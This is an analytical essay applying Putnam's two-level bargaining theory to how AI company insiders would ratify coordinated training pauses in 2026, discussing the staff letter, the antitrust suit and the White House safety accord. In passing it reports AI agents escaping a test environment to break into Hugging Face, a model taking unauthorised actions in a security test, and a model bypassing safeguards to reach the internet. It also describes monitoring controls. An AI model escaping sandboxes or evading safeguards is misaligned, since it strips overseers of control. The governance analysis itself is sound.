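| United States | An end to controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980 | Senior economic officials | Carter's closest political aides, opponents in Congress |

In smaller parts of the package, France and Britain went along with the Tokyo Round trade talks, Japan promised to import more and restrain its exports, and the United States promised to fight inflation.

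The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant to the end. Only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured but might not have got through his coalition otherwise. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press them harder about oil imports. In Tokyo, supporters of stimulus used American demands as one of their main arguments against the Finance Ministry. A disgruntled Finance Ministry official attributed the result 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed half and half.

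The governments carried out nearly all of the package, though Carter was the slowest. In April 1979 he decided to lift the oil controls in stages, which would bring American prices up to world levels by October 1981, after the 1980 presidential election. Supporters and opponents of the decision agreed that his promise at Bonn had been central to the administration's internal debate that winter.

Putnam concludes that the foreign pressure and the domestic minorities were both necessary. He admits that it is hard to know what the governments would have done without the summit, and economists have since disputed whether the policies were wise. But the case suggests that public statements are an unreliable guide to what a chief executive wants, since one who complains that the government is forcing the company to slow down may have asked the government to do it.

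### Reverberation and linked issues

Reverberation is the effect of outside pressure on the balance of opinion among insiders. Dieter Hiss, the German official who prepared the summit for Schmidt, wrote that summits often matter because they give a strong minority the few extra supporters it needs to become a majority.

Putnam suggests two reasons why insiders with their own interests would respond to foreigners. Offending foreign partners can harm insiders later, especially those who depend on these partners, such as international bankers. Insiders who are unsure of the right policy can also be persuaded by a message from abroad. One German sceptic came to support the plan in 1978 because even the cautious Bank for International Settlements, the central bankers' organisation in Basel, backed it.

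A warning from a rival's chief scientist might work the same way at an AI company. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. An engineer at Google or Anthropic who ignores activists may take his warning more seriously, since his own company has much to lose from a slowdown.

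Pressure can also produce a backlash, which Putnam calls negative reverberation. He expects it mostly when insiders see the source as an adversary. He thinks backlash is less common than pressure that works, because foreigners tend to stop pressing once they see that it is counterproductive. At a company, a demand to pause would probably provoke more suspicion if it came from a rival that needed time to catch up.

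The invented company's investors would accept a pause of up to 4 weeks even if rivals did not pause, because a = 4 and c = 1. A convincing warning that raised a to 6 would extend their limit to 6 weeks, and a backlash that lowered a to 3 would cut it to 3 weeks.

Linking issues can win votes without changing anybody's mind. Suppose most voters oppose higher oil prices, but some would accept them in return for more export jobs. Politicians at home cannot offer that trade, because the jobs depend on faster growth abroad. A foreign government can supply the growth, so an international deal can pass where a domestic one would fail. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage.

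A rival's pause is a benefit of this kind. Suppose four of a board's nine directors support an eight-week pause and five oppose it, but two of the opponents would accept it if the company's main rival stopped as well. The board cannot make the rival stop on its own. If the chief executive secures the rival's agreement, the pause passes six to three.

If the rival later restarts, those two directors will want to restart too. Directors who supported the pause because a warning persuaded them would have less reason to change their votes. Rivals who want a pause to last should therefore care about why insiders accepted it.

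Reverberation and linkage also limit what anyone can learn by calculating a company's win-set before talks begin. The talks themselves can move the limits.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The employees wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

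A copy of the list made that day, *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reproduces a calculation in which Andrew Trask compared slightly later counts with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers in the copy | Trask's share of staff | Senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|
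| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8 percent | Chief executive Dario Amodei; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3 percent | Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki; chief research officer Mark Chen |
| Google | 191 | 1.9 percent | Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; its head of AI safety, Anca Dragan |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated | Chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao |

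The remaining signers included John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. The number of signers later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

Anthropic endorsed the statement and said that its own research on self-improving AI pointed to the same need. OpenAI said that AI development might eventually accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. At two of the companies, then, management and the signers were on the same side, unlike in 2023, when OpenAI's staff revolted against their board.

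**An alliance between rivals' insiders.** Putnam's basic model omits direct contact between the two sides' insiders, which he left for later work. He warned that this omission is most misleading when an issue gets little public attention and the two sides negotiate often. His example was the European Community, where farmers' representatives from different countries dealt with one another directly. AI researchers are in a similar position, since many have worked for more than one of the companies and know their counterparts personally. Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped them organise the statement, The Decoder reported.

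Such an alliance can show insiders that the people who would have to carry out a rival's pause might be willing to do so, which their own chief executive can't credibly tell them. In an earlier example, investors would approve a six-week pause only if they thought rivals were at least two-thirds likely to match it. Seeing the rivals' chief scientists on the list could raise their estimate, though the absence of xAI could lower it again.

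The alliance has limited bargaining power because its members made no promise to one another, and none committed to stop work if a company refused to cooperate. In the letter, they asked a government to create an option that none of their companies could create alone. The employees were therefore attempting synergistic linkage, a task Putnam expected chief negotiators to perform.

About 4 percent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the letter, according to Trask's figures. Those who didn't sign were not necessarily opposed. Some would not have seen the letter in time, some may have feared for their careers, and others might have thought it too weak. The researcher Nate Soares, for example, criticised it for playing down the danger.

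The share of employees who sign is the share who support the request, s, multiplied by the probability that a supporter signs, r. Anthropic's 9.8 percent could mean that 98 percent of its staff agreed and one in ten of them signed, or that about 20 percent agreed and half signed. The gap between Anthropic and Google is just as ambiguous. Signing a letter that your chief executive has signed takes little courage, so r was probably higher at Anthropic, whatever the difference in support.

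People could sign without supporting a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Vie McCoy signed while opposing a stop, and Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The organisers attracted people with these different views by asking for tools and leaving the question of their use for later. A request to stop training for eight weeks would have attracted different and probably fewer signers.

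The seniority of the signers is better evidence than their number, because it shows that some people who could obstruct a pause at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accept in public that one may be needed. Finding out what the rest of the staff think would require a survey of a random sample. Answers from 400 employees would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and the questions could specify the length of the pause, what rivals would do and how employees' pay would change.

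### Paying the group that might refuse

A side payment is a benefit offered to a group in return for accepting a deal. Putnam argues that negotiators should judge such a payment mainly by how much it raises the chance of ratification, rather than by its total value to the other side. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements to get the Panama Canal Treaty through the Senate. Offering the same projects to senators who had already made up their minds would not have improved the treaty's chances.

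Suppose a government wants a 10-week pause from the invented company and can get rivals to match it. By the formulas used earlier, the pause is worth 15 to staff, 8 to the board, 0 to the computing partner and −10 to investors. A benefit worth 10 to the investors is enough to secure the deal. If the government divided its help equally among the four groups, it would have to provide 40 for the investors to receive 10. A 12-week pause would require much more help, with 24 going to the investors and 9.6 to the computing partner.

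In *Level II Negotiations*, Sebenius (2012) asks how each side can help the other deal with its internal opposition, whereas most advice tells negotiators how to handle their own. His opening example is Dominick Misino, a New York hostage negotiator, who faced an armed man who wanted to surrender but feared looking weak in front of a crowd of several hundred. Misino offered to make the arrest look as if it had taken force. The man put down his gun, screamed and struggled all the way to the police car while the crowd cheered him, and then thanked Misino.

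Diplomats have done similar things. Stuart Eizenstat, who negotiated for the United States over compensation for Nazi-era slave labour, had known his German counterpart, Otto Lambsdorff, for about 25 years. Lambsdorff told him that German companies were not offering enough money and suggested that President Clinton write to the chancellor. By Eizenstat's account, the letter helped secure much of the money.

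Sebenius also takes up the negotiation writer William Ury's idea of drafting the other side's "acceptance speech". The negotiator works out what the other side's leader will tell supporters, which criticisms they will make, and how the leader can answer. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, which he had no intention of doing anyway. Khrushchev could then withdraw his missiles and tell the communist world that he had saved the Cuban revolution.

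The chief executive of an AI company that has agreed to pause needs a speech that will persuade investors to accept it. The chief executive might say that the main rival stopped on the same day, that outside evaluators are checking both companies, and that either can restart if the other does. The rival makes most of these claims possible by accepting inspection. But it can also undermine the speech if its own chief executive boasts to staff that the pause will preserve their lead, because the other company's investors will probably hear about it. Sebenius describes a similar case after an unofficial Israeli–Palestinian peace negotiation, when an Israeli participant told people at home that the Palestinians had given up the right of return. Palestinians denied this almost at once, and the initiative lost support.

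Even well-targeted help can fail. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund's negotiator met Italian unions and left-wing leaders, then rewrote the Fund's proposal to emphasize long-term investment while keeping its short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but their support collapsed when the party's moderates and hardliners quarreled.

Engineers have a reason to leave for a company that is still training models if the stock they have yet to receive loses value during a pause. A company that pays staff to accept a pause should therefore pay the people whom rivals would hire. If 100 of its 1,000 employees fit that description, a $300,000 bonus for each of them would cost $30 million, compared with $300 million for everyone, though the other 900 may resent being left out. The company should pay the bonus at the end of the pause so that it doesn't go to people who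 leave before then.

Rivals could help by promising not to recruit from one another during the pause, but such a promise is legally risky. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies over agreements not to approach each other's employees. It would be safer for a rival to pause too, since anyone it recruited would then have no training run to join.

A government could reduce investors' losses from a pause by renting the idle chips and using them to test models. In the earlier estimate, a six-week delay wasted about $870 million if half the capacity in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX stood idle. If the government rented that half at 50 percent of the contract price, the waste would fall to about $435 million. The rent would go to the company, which would benefit its investors. A computing partner without a fixed contract would need a different kind of help,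 such as a government order to replace the developer's.

Such payments are politically difficult because the public would be paying some of the world's richest companies to wait. They also give investors another reason to understate how long a pause they would accept.

A government can often do more for investors by binding their competitors than by paying the investors themselves. The invented company's investors value a 10-week pause at −60 if rivals keep training and at −10 if they stop. A rule that stops everyone is worth 50 to these investors, and a side payment has to cover only the remaining 10. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories wanted something like this, in the form of neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The rule is worth 50 only if investors believe it will bind the rival they fear most,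 so an American law does much less for them if that rival is in China.

### Whether leaders known for caution pay more

According to a popular saying in American politics, only Nixon could go to China, because voters trusted a famous anti-communist not to give too much away. In *The Ratification Premium*, the political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz ask whether a dove, a leader known for wanting to cut weapons, can make such deals too. They conclude that a dove can, but has to make more concessions at home to win approval.

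Their formal model has a president, a swing senator whose vote decides ratification, and an expert senator. The president and the expert know whether the foreign state can be trusted to keep an arms treaty, but the swing senator doesn't. A moderate or hawkish president would sign only if the treaty were safe, so the signature reassures the swing senator. A strong dove wants to cut weapons anyway and might sign even if the other side were likely to cheat, so the swing senator waits for the expert's endorsement. If the expert is more hawkish than the swing senator, the expert can demand something in return, usually higher military spending on things the treaty doesn't cover.

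In the model, even an endorsement that the president has bought carries information, because an expert who knew that the treaty was unsafe would demand a higher price. The swing senator can see what the president paid and infer whether the treaty is safe.

Kreps and her co-authors then compare two pairs of treaties with Moscow, each pair having one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Treaty | President | What the president gave for support | Result |
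|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | Submarine and bomber programmes he wanted anyway | Senate approved it 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Growth in defence spending of about 4 percent, up from 3 | Carter withdrew it |
| SORT, 2002 | Bush | Almost nothing | Senate approved it with no votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | A plan to spend about $85 billion over ten years on nuclear modernisation | Senate approved it 71–26 |

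Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator respected on military affairs, who asked for defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent. Carter resisted for months and then agreed to most of the increase. The deal seemed within reach until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, after which no concession would have been enough. Obama spent much of 2010 courting the Republican senator Jon Kyl. Kyl withdrew his support anyway, but the spending plan helped win over another Republican, Bob Corker.

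The pattern fits the theory, but it rests on only four treaties. Relations with Moscow were also worse when the two Democrats sought approval, so either of them might have conceded less in a calmer year. As Kreps and colleagues acknowledge, an opponent who wants to deny the president a victory behaves the same way as one who doubts the treaty.

The same problem arises in a company, where the swing senator's place is taken by investors who can't judge whether a new model is dangerous. Suppose it is dangerous 30 percent of the time. A cautious chief executive always asks for a pause when the model is dangerous, and asks half the time when it isn't. A bolder one asks 60 percent of the time when the model is dangerous and 5 percent when it isn't. The chance that the model is dangerous is therefore about 46 percent when the cautious executive asks for a pause and about 84 percent when the bolder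 one does.

By this reasoning, Altman's remarks about pacing should move sceptical investors more than Amodei's. Axios describes Altman as a leading proponent of faster AI, and he said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A cautious chief executive might need an endorsement from someone who is known to hate delays and has seen the test results, such as a head of sales or a technically expert investor. In return, the endorser could ask for a larger computing budget once the pause ends. A company could also pause one model while speeding up the next, much as Obama cut deployed warheads and agreed to modernise the arsenal.

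The premium would probably be smaller in a company, because people who distrust cautious leaders can avoid working for them or buying their shares, whereas a president has to deal with whichever senators the voters send. At Anthropic, the founders' votes also leave investors with little power to withhold approval. A reputation for caution probably makes it harder for a chief executive to convince investors that a pause is necessary, but easier to convince rivals that it will last, since they have more reason to believe a promise from someone who wanted to pause all along.

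### Officials who oppose a pause

Some outside pressure in 2026 pushed insiders away from accepting limits on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". President Trump also rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

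Statements like these can reverberate inside a company as strongly as warnings do. An investor who opposes a pause can now say that it would harm the country as well as the share price. An undecided director may worry about federal contracts. Bessent's claim keeps c high in the formula because it implies that at least one important rival will never match a pause.

Bessent may be right about China, but nobody can find out without making an offer. The signers of the July letter wanted an international effort for that reason, and Ball argued that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. But a government that has announced that the other side will refuse has little reason to ask. The announcement also weakens any American developer that wants to make its own pledge conditional on Chinese companies doing the same, because insiders will assume the condition can't be met.

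### The antitrust suit and the companies' request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) in a federal court in California. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

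The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing on restraint among themselves, which they call a "shortcut". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that private deals between profit-seeking companies would make AI more dangerous.

Much of the case relied on statements by the companies' own leaders. Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between laboratories or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint includes both statements. The Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements that restrain competition.

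Under that law, plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and behaving alike is not an agreement. The September endorsements had no common text, which made them weak as a pact but should help the companies in court. The July letter did have a common text, but its signers addressed it to the government, and American courts generally protect joint requests for government action. The suit may well fail, but it can still affect what insiders will ratify in the meantime, because successful plaintiffs in private antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a slowdown reduced the value of the service by 5 percent for six months, the subscribers would lose $300 million, and the companies could owe $900 million.

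This kind of legal risk applies to pauses agreed with rivals, which investors would otherwise like best. The invented company's investors accept a pause of up to 8 weeks if rivals match it and up to 4 if they don't. If the legal risk subtracts a fixed 3.5 from the value investors place on any agreement with rivals, they will accept a matched pause of only 1 to 7 weeks. If it subtracts more than 8, they will refuse every such agreement, though they would still let the company pause alone for 4 weeks.

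A waiver would remove that cost, and the companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they wanted as broad, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "narrow waiver". The phrase "moat-digging" expresses the administration's suspicion that established companies want protection from newcomers. Senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time.

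Critics of the industry agreed with him about the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection. One answer it proposed was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The experts also considered whether regulators should issue clearer guidance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

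Antitrust guidance might be enough for shared safety tests or reports of dangerous incidents. It would do less to reassure a nervous board about a joint halt in training, which is much closer to the restriction of output that antitrust law exists to prevent. A law requiring every developer to pause would remove both the antitrust risk and the fear of being overtaken by American rivals, but it would need support from a government whose Treasury secretary says the country cannot pause. The only legally safe choice for a developer that wants to act sooner is to slow down alone and hope that others follow.

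## Testing the account on the slowdowns and accord of 2026

AI developers slowed down several times in 2026, and six companies signed a safety accord with the White House. None of them tried a long pause agreed with rivals, but these episodes are enough to compare the two-level account with the simpler model that treats each company as one rational player.

In the simpler model, a company pledges restraint when it expects to gain from it, and the gain depends largely on what rivals do. The company should slow down when they do, or when an accident makes continuing look less worthwhile. The two-level account includes this reasoning and adds that the terms of a pledge depend on which insiders could block it, and that a pledge can fail even if the chief executive still wants to keep it.

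| What outsiders might learn | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A company slowed down soon after a rival did, or after an accident | Fits both accounts, so the simpler one is enough |
| A draft pledge became shorter after a particular inside group objected | Supports the two-level account |
| Two companies faced the same rivals and dangers but promised different things, because different insiders could refuse | Supports the two-level account |
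| A pledge lapsed while the chief executive was still fighting for it | Supports the two-level account |
| A group that supposedly could block a pledge opposed it, and the company kept it anyway | Counts against the two-level account |

A sceptic could object that a company's internal politics can explain any outcome afterwards, and an explanation that fits every possible outcome gets no support from the one that happened. If a company pauses for six weeks, its insiders must have accepted six weeks. If it doesn't pause, somebody must have refused. If the pause ends early, somebody must have changed their mind.

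Internal records could help distinguish the two accounts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks the accounts equally likely, and each makes a short pause 80 percent likely. Seeing a short pause leaves the odds even. Then board minutes come out showing that investors cut a planned 12-week pause to 6. If the observer had given such a discovery a 10 percent chance under the two-level account and a 1 percent chance under the simpler one, the two-level account is now about 91 percent likely. A chief executive's claim that investors cut the pause would be much weaker evidence, because blaming investors is convenient.

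The objection defeats explanations made up after the event, but not the theory itself. Anyone using the theory should say beforehand which group would refuse what, and then look for evidence other than the outcome. The same applies to the simpler model, since an analyst who chooses a company's expected gains afterwards can make any decision look rational.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and two incidents involving Anthropic's models became public later that month. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. After these incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Nolan reported on 2 September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

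OpenAI also slowed the release of a new model, Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" risk level in its preparedness framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

No government or rival is known to have asked for these pauses. Some people in the industry thought the pauses resulted directly from the July staff letter. One was the commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked on X whether this was a "success story" for the letter. Anthropic mentioned the letter in its post when it promised to say more about coordinated pacing. But the incidents that alarmed the signers also alarmed the companies, so the pauses might have happened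 without the letter. In April, before the letter or the July incidents, Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work.

A few days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios therefore described a standoff in which OpenAI had given way first. In the simplest race model, a rival's refusal to slow down makes slowing down less attractive, so OpenAI's decision looks surprising.

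This is less surprising given Anthropic's own pause, which followed the late-July incidents and lasted several weeks. Anthropic had probably already stopped some training when it said that no pause was necessary. The statement was consistent with the pause, since a company can pause without thinking that its safety policy requires it to. But anyone who had used public statements to test the one-player model in August would have recorded the wrong moves. OpenAI may have been equally misinformed about Anthropic.

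The pauses needed the cooperation of the people who ran the training, and the slower release affected the teams waiting to sell Astra. Neither group is known to have resisted. The clearer signs of pressure at OpenAI came from people worried about safety. Its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams had all recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

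If Freedman is right, some of OpenAI's staff were refusing to ratify the decision to carry on, which is the reverse of the usual worry about a pause. But he does not work there, and people leave jobs for many reasons. His claim also fits the simpler model if the loss of researchers is counted as a disadvantage of not pausing. To tell the two accounts apart, one would need to know whether Altman wanted to continue and the researchers stopped him, or he wanted to pause anyway.

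*The New York Times* reported in September that employees had warned OpenAI's executives about safety months before the July break-in and that the executives had ignored them, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The company paused only after the break-in. Management may have revised its own estimate of the danger. The break-in may also have given worried employees the extra supporters they had lacked, as foreign pressure did for the German advocates of stimulus in 1978.

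According to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training again in September, this time of its most powerful models, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 29 September Altman said the company would put off its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

The two-level account can explain why OpenAI postponed its listing. A chief executive who expects to make unpopular decisions has good reason not to bring in thousands of new shareholders first. However, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and they would also have opinions about those decisions. Anthropic acted in the opposite order, pausing in the summer, listing in November and then announcing a longer delay.

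The companies did not say in advance how long the August pauses would last, so nobody can tell whether they kept to them. OpenAI held back its Astra model but had released a version of it by November. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, defended this flexibility, arguing that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than fixing a delay. But outsiders cannot know whether a company has had enough time or its insiders have run out of patience.

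OpenAI did adopt one kind of pause with clear terms. Its new monitoring tools alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and the activity stops automatically if the teams cannot resolve the alert within that window. Insiders have to accept such a rule only once, because each later stoppage goes ahead without a new argument. However, these stoppages are far less disruptive than a halt in training.

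### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run the model, and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January.

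Anthropic took three further steps, each of which affected different people:

- It moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety projects. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that they came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, the teams that push the company's models forward.
- It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
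- It began the 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants other companies to slow down too.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that these extra steps made the announcement more than a delay, because moving researchers away from capabilities work is expensive.

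No outside party is known to have requested a six-week delay, though pressure on Anthropic had been building. Safety advocates were criticising the company. A few weeks earlier, METR had examined internal data, interviewed staff and reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The report that many of the company's employees thought its strongest models were unsafe to release came out six days before the announcement.

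Inside the company, the delay required the transferred staff to cooperate and the board at least to tolerate it. No objection from the staff, the board or any computing partner is publicly known. Shareholders could not object beforehand, because the company told them only at the end of the month in which training had been due to start. The share price rose that day, which is weak evidence that they approved.

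The terms are what one would expect if Amodei had designed them to avoid a refusal. Current models stayed on sale, researchers got other work instead of sitting idle, and the computing capacity had other uses. But a single rational player would also choose the least disruptive way to gain six weeks, so the terms do not show that anyone inside had threatened to object. To prefer the two-level explanation, we would need evidence of a longer draft or of a complaint that changed the plan.

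Anthropic's listing on 19 November offers a slightly better test, because it changed the company's ownership while its main rivals stayed the same. If public shareholders had gained a real veto, Anthropic should have become less willing to slow down. Instead it announced a delay of at least six weeks, after a pause of "several weeks" in the summer. That counts against the idea that any large group of new investors will keep a company from slowing down, but it is consistent with the two-level account as applied to Anthropic, since the founders' votes and the trust leave outside shareholders with little power to block a slowdown.

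Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing despite the sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it is forced to act by circumstances that are hard to see from outside. If so, outsiders may mistake a forced decision for the leadership's preference, or the reverse.

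Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's closest American rival, and between 12 and 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group uses a computer model of AI progress to project how long a measure would delay particular capabilities, and it gives the median because the possible results vary widely. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

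Two to three days is only 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. The figure is this low mainly because Anthropic held back a training run but did not stop its research. For example, suppose training the next model would have taken 20 weeks, and researchers use the six-week wait to find a method that cuts training time by 10 percent. Training now takes 18 weeks, so the model is finished four weeks late instead of six. Other experiments during the wait could also bring later models forward.

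Both figures can be right, because Amodei was describing the company's position in the race and Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. Neither figure measures security, which Anthropic said was the main reason for the delay. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if the delay did not change when dangerous capabilities arrived, provided the work made the weights harder to steal.

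The gap between the figures also affects who would accept a delay. Investors and sales staff care about how late the next model is, while a rival or a government may care more about how much the whole field slows down. A delay can therefore hurt insiders and still give outsiders very little. But researchers may readily accept this sort of delay because they can continue most of their work, which is also why Lifland's group thinks it achieves so little.

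Lifland estimates that the legally required wait of 60 to 90 days proposed by Amodei would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the estimate is roughly right, the rule would achieve much more than the six-week delay, but it would also interfere much more with the research that Anthropic's staff have been able to continue.

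The delay runs until January, so it is too early to say whether Anthropic has kept to it. The decision to delay is consistent with the company's choice in February to weaken its promise to pause. Karnofsky had argued against pauses that might last for years, with careless rivals close behind, and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice. A one-player model would explain both decisions by the difference in how much Anthropic stood to lose.

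### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the term Trump wants the government to use for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Unlike the endorsements of a slower pace earlier that month, the accord had a common text and a government as a party, so it was closer to the agreements that Putnam studied.

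Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for their frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
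3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company trains or releases models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

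Trump, the outside party, did not want to demand much more, since he opposed new AI legislation and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it only a start. A government that wanted a slowdown would have tested the companies' insiders much harder.

The accord may have passed easily because it required little. Each company's board had to accept an independent committee, and managers had to let outsiders examine their controls, but no resistance from boards, staff or investors is publicly known. At Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the men who signed also controlled the shareholder vote, so no internal body could overrule them. The other companies had to adjust to the requirements, though some were already familiar with much of what these involved.

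Anthropic had already promised embedded evaluators, and its board had a safety and risk committee. OpenAI's nonprofit parent had a safety committee with power to halt a release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also been planning their own standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. An agreement to meet and discuss standards therefore required little of these three companies that they weren't already preparing to do.

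That all six companies signed the same text also suggests that it was undemanding. If each had a 60 percent chance of accepting a more demanding text, and they decided independently, the chance that all six accepted would be less than 5 percent. With a 95 percent chance each, it would be about 74 percent. But the companies did not decide independently, because their leaders were sitting around a table with the president and each could see that the others were willing to sign.

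That setting may also have made approval easier by making refusal riskier. The administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Insiders who might have rejected the accord in a quiet meeting could have preferred it to another fight with the government. The light terms and the bad no-agreement outcome probably both helped, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much each contributed. But the light terms explain the approval well enough without assuming that inside opposition had to be overcome.

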